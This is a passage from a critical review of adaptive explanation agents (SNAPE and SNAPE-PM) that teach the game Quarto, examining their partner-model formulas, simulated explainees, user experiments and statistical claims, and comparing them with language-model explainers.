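SNAPE-PM rebuilds its decision problem after every reaction from the explainee, whereas SNAPE did so only at the end of a block. SNAPE-PM also has more moves. It can introduce a fact with a plain statement or a comparison to another game, deepen a fact with a comparison, and answer questions.

Expertise decides between a statement and a comparison. In the preprint, the level of understanding after each is:

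- plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + α*e*/*c*)
- comparison: 0.5 × (1 + *e*²/*c*)

With α set to 0.5, the comparison gives the higher value when *e* exceeds 0.5. For Jonas, the chess player, with an expertise of perhaps 0.8, a statement of a fact of complexity 2 yields 0.60 and a comparison with chess yields 0.66. For a beginner with an expertise of 0.3, the statement yields 0.54 and the comparison 0.52. The differences are small, and the beginner's two values are far above the 0.15 that SNAPE would have given the same person. The journal version keeps α at 0.5 and describes the same relationship, a linear gain for statements and a steeper one for comparisons. Both versions describe the steeper gain as exponential, but it is quadratic in the preprint's formula.

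The preprint's rule for deepening is less convincing. A successful repetition or example raises the level of understanding from *u* to *u* + (1 − *u*)/2 + α*e*/*c*, while added information or a comparison raises it to *u* + (1 − *u*)/2 + *e*²/*c*. For a simple fact (*c* = 1) at a level of 0.6 and an expertise of 0.8, these formulas give 1.2 and 1.44, but a level above 1 has no meaning. If the program cuts such values off at 1, an expert gains equally from all four moves and the intended preference for comparisons disappears. Since every fact starts at 0.5 or more, one successful deepening move raises it to at least 0.75, the level at which SNAPE stopped.

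Attentiveness (*a*) now affects the choice of move. Simple moves, which repeat or add information, succeed with probability (1 + *a*)/2. Examples and comparisons are more demanding and succeed with probability *a*. At an attentiveness of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.30, so a simple move is more than twice as likely to succeed. At 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.90, so the agent loses little by choosing an example or comparison.

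The explainee's cognitive load limits how much the agent says in one utterance. The explainee's capacity is *v* = (1 − load) × 5, so a load of 0.6 leaves a capacity of 2. SNAPE-PM looks for neighbouring facts in the graph whose complexities add up to about that number, either two facts of complexity 1 or one fact of complexity 2. Load also affects answers to yes-or-no questions. If the explainee asks "So it is a game for two?", the agent can reply with a bare "Yes" or rephrase the question as a statement. The formulas favour the bare answer when load is below 0.5 and the rephrasing when it is above.

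The rewards keep the explanation in order. The reward for introducing a new fact is the average level of understanding of its prerequisites, minus 1. If Jonas has reached 0.8 on one prerequisite and 0.4 on the other, the agent receives a penalty of 0.4 points, which shrinks as he understands the prerequisites better. Deepening a fact carries a penalty of at least 1 point, which grows with the fact's distance from the last topic and so discourages the agent from jumping about. Answering a question carries no penalty, unless nobody has asked it, in which case the penalty is large.

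To respond in real time, SNAPE-PM drops pointless options, such as introducing a fact twice, before it starts searching. The preprint version took the two best search results and merged them into one utterance if they belonged together. The journal version takes the three best results and uses a fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemma 3 to interpret typed questions. It also limits the Bayesian network to 20 time steps instead of 1,000 and carries over the last ten whenever the network restarts.

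### SNAPE-PM with simulated explainees

For the preprint, Robrecht and colleagues simulated 140 dialogues with each of five explainees. Four behaved consistently, with reactions drawn from fixed probabilities. These were the three from the first simulation, with new settings, and Neville, who is eager but finds learning hard.

| Explainee | Steps with a reaction | Steps with substantive feedback | Share of reactions that were positive | Mean length in steps | Mean estimate of expertise |
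|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 90% | 40% | 90% | 135 | 0.79 |
| Ron | 40% | 10% | 80% | 173 | 0.61 |
| Harry | 60% | 20% | 30% | 375 | 0.47 |
| Neville | 80% | 40% | 30% | 482 | 0.47 |

The agent explained very differently to each of them. With Hermione and Ron it mostly introduced new facts, while with Harry and Neville it mostly deepened old ones. It preferred adding information to repeating it for Hermione and did the reverse for Harry, as the formulas were designed to make it do. Explanations for Neville took longer than those for Harry because Neville reacted more often. The two were equally likely to be negative when they reacted, but Neville gave negative feedback in 56 per cent of the steps and Harry in 42 per cent. SNAPE-PM therefore gives a longer explanation to an explainee who reports every difficulty than to one who reports only some.

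The agent used comparisons more often than plain statements for all four explainees, including Harry and Neville, whose average estimated expertise was below 0.5, the point at which the agent should switch from plain statements to comparisons. Their estimates fluctuated, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so they must have been above 0.5 some of the time. The two options also have almost the same value near that point. For a simple fact and an expertise of 0.47, they differ by less than 0.01, which is a small difference for a search based on random simulations to detect. Even so, beginners heard many comparisons with games they might not know, which the formulas should have prevented.

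The simulations hardly tested cognitive load. All the explainees had the same distribution of typing signals, and their average loads stayed between 0.20 and 0.31, which corresponds to capacities of about 3.5 to 4. At these loads the bare "Yes" always ranks highest, and the agent did prefer it for every explainee.

The fifth explainee, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps, being either attentive or inattentive and either quick or slow to understand. SNAPE-PM followed these changes at an uneven pace. Its estimate of her expertise fell rapidly when she went from quick to slow while attentive, but rose very gradually when she went from slow to quick while inattentive. Robrecht and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback affecting its estimates of both expertise and attentiveness.

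Luna gave positive feedback in 21 per cent of the steps when she was quick but inattentive, and in 27 per cent when she was slow but attentive, so judged by positive feedback alone, she looks less expert when she is quick. The agent cannot easily distinguish an explainee who knows little from one who knows a lot but rarely gives feedback. Expertise is also supposed to stay constant during a conversation, but the agent's estimate of it rose and fell with Luna's behaviour. This suggests that the estimate measures something closer to how well the explanation is currently going.

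The simulations showed that both agents respond to feedback. They could not show whether the agents' inferences are true of people, because the researchers built the simulated explainees on the same assumptions as the agents, namely that experts give positive feedback and attentive listeners give plenty of it. The explainees also did not learn anything. Hermione's reactions were positive nine times out of ten whether the agent chose a good comparison or a useless one, so the results do not indicate that the chosen moves explain Quarto better than others would. The preprint's extremely small p-values (one is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰) are not evidence of this either, because running more simulations can make them even smaller.

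Real users also behaved differently from the simulated ones. Robrecht and colleagues compared the earlier user study with small studies of people explaining to each other. The relative frequency of substantive feedback ranged from 0 to 0.6 between people, but only from 0 to 0.1 with the agent. Hermione and Neville, at 0.4, gave such feedback far more often than any user in the agent study, and even taciturn Ron matched the most active user. Positive feedback, the only direct signal of expertise, was fairly rare too. Users who hardly type give SNAPE-PM little evidence of their cognitive load, and they will seem uncooperative even if they would have asked a human explainer many questions.

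## What experiments with human users found

Kopp's group has tested its agents in three online experiments with people, who, unlike simulated explainees, can learn Quarto. Participants in each experiment answered 32 questions after the explanation. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, 24 of these were statements to judge true or false, such as "a player who completes a row has to shout 'Done'". For the other eight, participants looked at a picture of a game in progress and chose the best action.

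The researchers call the score on the picture questions "deep understanding". These questions measure enabledness, while the true-or-false questions mostly measure comprehension. "General understanding" appears to be the score on the whole test, so better answers to the picture questions raise both scores. A gain in one therefore does not independently confirm a gain in the other.

### Static and continuous adaptation

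*A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) compared an agent that adapted continuously to the user with one that adapted only statically and one that did not adapt. According to the group's later summary in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling*, both kinds of adaptation improved general understanding, but only continuous adaptation significantly improved deep understanding.

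Kopp's group takes this as confirmation that explanations are better when they adapt during the conversation. That conclusion needs a direct comparison between the two adaptive agents, because one agent can differ significantly from a baseline while another just misses significance, even if the two hardly differ from each other. The test of SNAPE-PM has the same problem.

The 2023 experiment also exposed repetition as a weakness. *Integrating Representational Gestures into Automatically Generated Embodied Explanations* (Robrecht, Voss and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents like SNAPE tend to repeat themselves when users give little feedback, often because they underestimate what the users know. SNAPE is likely to do this because its predictions for beginners are cautious, so a quiet user who understood a rule at once may hear it several times. SNAPE could also state only one fact per utterance,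 so the group let the next version combine related facts.

### A speaking character with gestures

For the 2024 experiment, the researchers gave the agent a body and a voice. A virtual character explained Quarto in German, using sentences that a fine-tuned Llama 2 language model had written in advance. The explanation did not adapt to the participant, because the researchers wanted only the gestures to vary. They assigned 50 people to each of four versions:

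- In the baseline version, the character kept its arms at its sides and moved them slightly.
- In the beat version, it made rhythmic hand movements that carry no meaning of their own. A program assembled these from recordings of TED talks.
- In the iconic version, it made gestures that depict what is being said. The researchers recorded these themselves and added them only where the character introduced new information.
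- The mixed version combined beat and iconic gestures.

The researchers had predicted that the mixed version would produce the best understanding, but it did not do significantly better than the baseline. Participants who saw only iconic gestures did worse than the baseline group on general understanding (p = .033) and deep understanding (p = .023), though not on the true-or-false questions alone. Robrecht and colleagues suspect that interpreting the gestures while following complicated rules overloaded participants, but they did not measure cognitive load. They also seem not to have corrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six possible pairs, and neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons. The experiment gives no reason to expect these gestures to help, and only weak evidence that they harm understanding.

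The participants also rated the character on 16 qualities, such as trust and likeability. Of the 96 possible comparisons (16 qualities for each of six pairs of groups), five were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance alone. In one of the five, participants found the character more engaging with beat gestures than with none.

The researchers base their more positive conclusion, that the embodied agent improves understanding, on a comparison of these scores with those from 2023. All four groups did better than the people who had read the non-adaptive text explanation. The group whose character made no gestures also outscored the people who had used the adaptive text agent, on both general (p < .001) and deep understanding (p = .016).

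However, the two experiments differed in more than the presence of a body. The 2024 participants heard the explanation instead of reading it, and the sentences were new and sometimes combined several facts. Robrecht and colleagues acknowledge that better sentences could account for the improvement. The comparison is awkward for A01 because an explanation that did not adapt produced better results than one that did. Wording and delivery may matter more than the kind of adaptation SNAPE could perform.

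### SNAPE-PM against two simpler versions

The largest test of the partner model is the 2026 experiment with SNAPE-PM. Kopp's group preregistered the experiment, recording the plan in advance, and recruited 199 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A pilot had suggested that some participants were using language models to complete online studies, so in addition to the usual checks, the researchers asked participants to name the colour of a word and explain one of their answers.

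About 66 people used each of three versions. All three displayed one utterance at a time in a speech bubble for five to eight seconds, depending on its length.

| | Baseline | Knowledge-adaptive | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the user | Not possible | Smileys and typed questions | Smileys and typed questions |
| What the agent updates | Nothing | Level of understanding of each fact | The same, plus expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness |
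| How it explains | One plain statement per fact | All moves | All moves |
| Mean number of turns (standard deviation) | 80 (0) | 147.4 (37.3) | 146.2 (49.2) |
| General understanding compared with baseline | – | t = 1.862, p = .194 | t = 2.636, p = .028 |
| Deep understanding compared with baseline | – | t = 1.768, p = .238 | t = 2.548, p = .036 |

The p-values in the table include a Bonferroni correction. The fully adaptive agent's advantage over the baseline was moderate, at about 0.46 standard deviations in general understanding and 0.44 in deep understanding. The test's difficulty was suitable for the participants, since nobody got the highest or lowest possible score for general understanding and only a few did for deep understanding.

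Overall, the three groups' ratings of the explanations on the 13-item questionnaire did not differ significantly. On single items, users of both adaptive agents felt more in control and rated the agent as more adaptive than baseline users did, unsurprisingly, since baseline users could not influence anything. Baseline users found their explanation more consistent (p < .001 against either adaptive agent). They also rated it as more relevant (p = .03) and better structured (p = .046) than users of the fully adaptive agent rated theirs, but with 13 items these two results could easily be due to chance. The two adaptive agents did not differ significantly on any item, so users do not seem to have noticed the broader partner model.

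Kopp's group sees the lower consistency as a natural consequence of co-construction, because an explanation that follows the user's feedback departs from a fixed plan. The researchers also found a more specific cause in the conversation records. Sometimes the agent correctly identified a user's question but explained something else first. It did this when the requested fact was complex and the user had understood few or none of its prerequisites.

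If Jonas asks how to choose a safe piece before he has heard about the four properties, Mira might also put off the answer, but she would tell him that she needs to explain the pieces first. SNAPE-PM changed the subject without saying why. The group plans to have the agent explain such decisions through metacommunication.

### What the broader partner model added

SNAPE-PM, the fully adaptive agent, outperformed the baseline, but the agent that adapts only to the user's knowledge did not. Understanding did not differ significantly between the two adaptive groups, so the results do not support the researchers' conclusion that SNAPE-PM explains more effectively and efficiently than the knowledge-adaptive agent.

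The published figures allow a rough estimate of the difference between the two adaptive agents. If the groups were equal in size and similar in spread, the t value was about 0.8 on both scores, while significance would require about 2. The difference would then be less than 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment would need more than 800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. This experiment was too small to show whether the broader partner model helps a little or not at all.

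The evidence for greater efficiency is no stronger. The fully adaptive explanations were about one turn shorter out of 147, which is not a significant difference. The fully adaptive agent combined several facts in 6.47 per cent of its turns, compared with 5.68 per cent for the knowledge-adaptive agent (p = .03), a difference of only about one combined utterance per explanation.

The fully adaptive explanations also varied more in length, which the researchers interpret as a sign of successful adaptation. The variation would be such a sign if the longer explanations went to the people who needed them, but an agent that misjudged its users at random would also produce explanations of very different lengths. The researchers say both adaptive agents were cautious in estimating what users had understood, so some of the extra turns probably covered facts that people had already grasped.

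The comparison also depended on the values the researchers chose for the knowledge-adaptive agent. They fixed its estimates of expertise and cooperativeness at 0.75 and those of cognitive load and attentiveness at 0.5. The agent therefore treated everyone as a fairly experienced player, and its formulas favoured comparisons with other games even for people who had never played chess. Even if the fully adaptive agent had clearly done better, an agent with better fixed values might have done as well without updating them during the conversation.

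The fully adaptive agent's advantage over the baseline has stronger statistical support, but it could have several causes. The baseline users saw 80 utterances, which took about 7 to 11 minutes at the display times used. The adaptive explanations ran to about 146 utterances, or 12 to 20 minutes, not counting pauses for typing. Users of the adaptive agents had more time with the material and saw repetitions and examples that the baseline users did not. They could also ask questions, and they received a reminder after five turns without feedback, which may have kept them alert. These differences could have improved their scores even if the agent had chosen its moves badly.

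A study could separate these causes by showing some participants an explanation that SNAPE-PM had produced for somebody else. They would see as many utterances and repetitions as the original user, but the explanation would not be adapted to them. If they learned less than people who received explanations adapted to them, adaptation would be the more likely cause, though the researchers would also have to account for the benefit of giving feedback.

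Kopp's group has instead proposed ablation studies, which would switch off one feature of the partner model at a time. They point out that a program, unlike a human explainer, can easily be made to ignore how attentive a listener is. These studies would avoid many of the problems with the baseline, because every version would accept feedback and use the same moves. But removing one feature will probably change the results even less than removing the updates to all four features did, so the experiments would need many more participants.

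### Asking questions without a partner model

An experiment outside Quarto suggests that interaction can help even if the system doesn't model its user. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues taught 200 lay people how a machine-learning model predicts income. The participants first judged ten cases by intuition. They then worked through ten examples, guessing the outcome of each before they saw the model's prediction and explanations of it. After each example, they predicted the outcome for a slightly altered case. Finally, they tried to predict the model's answers for the first ten cases without help.

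One group received all the explanations for each example in a static report. The other chose from a list of prepared questions and read the answers in a chat window. The chat group predicted the model's answers better at the end (p < .004).

This design avoids one weakness of the SNAPE-PM experiment. The static group could see every explanation, so the chat group's better results cannot be due to having access to more information. The chat system also did not estimate anything about its users, who chose what to ask. Being able to ask questions may also explain some of SNAPE-PM's advantage over its baseline, whose users could not ask any. The experiment is closer to the usual concern of explainable AI, but it did not test whether a partner model would help there.

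### Language models as explainers

A large language model can answer open questions and rephrase an explanation without anyone writing formulas for it. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, including Robrecht and Kopp, 2025) tested how well one could act as an explainer. Participants spent up to 15 minutes learning about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers analysed data from 277 participants. They told one version of the model simply to act as an explainer, and gave the other definitions of monitoring and scaffolding with instructions to use both.

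With the detailed instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and asked more questions to check their understanding. Participants sent it 9.3 messages on average, compared with 8.2 for the simpler version, and talked to it for about a minute longer. In some cases this seemed to improve their understanding, but the model did not consistently work out what they had understood and adjust to it. Both versions also tended to lecture. Even with the detailed instructions, the model's replies averaged 12 sentences, whereas SNAPE-PM usually presents one fact at a time.

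Kopp's group cites this experiment as evidence that language models cannot yet fully handle such dialogues. The experiment tested one model from 2024 with two sets of instructions, and Fichtel and colleagues expected that the instructions could be improved. Current models are far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to how well they would explain Quarto.

The scores from this experiment and the SNAPE-PM experiment also cannot be used to judge which agent explains better, because the two experiments differed in language, participants and procedure. When the group published its SNAPE-PM experiment in February 2026, it had not yet compared SNAPE-PM with an agent run entirely by a language model, and it listed this comparison as future work.

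One of the group's reasons for building an explicit partner model, instead of leaving the decisions to a language model, is that language models reason poorly and invent facts. The group bases the claim about reasoning on papers from 2025, but models have improved so much since then that poor reasoning is no longer a good reason to prefer SNAPE-PM.

The argument from inspectability is stronger because it does not depend on how capable language models are. Researchers can look up SNAPE-PM's estimate of a user's attentiveness and trace how it led the system to repeat a rule, but they cannot trace a language model's decisions through its internal workings in the same way. Asking the model for its reasons is not reliable either, because, as the group notes, citing Chen and colleagues, language models' explanations do not always reflect their actual reasoning.

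Errors are easier to find in an estimate that can be inspected, though the estimate may still be inaccurate. For example, anyone who reads the preprint can check the formula that can push a level of understanding above 1. SNAPE-PM is not fully open to inspection because it relies on Gemma 3 for typed questions. An agent can combine a planner with a language model, as the speaking character did when SNAPE's planner selected the facts and Llama 2 supplied the sentences.
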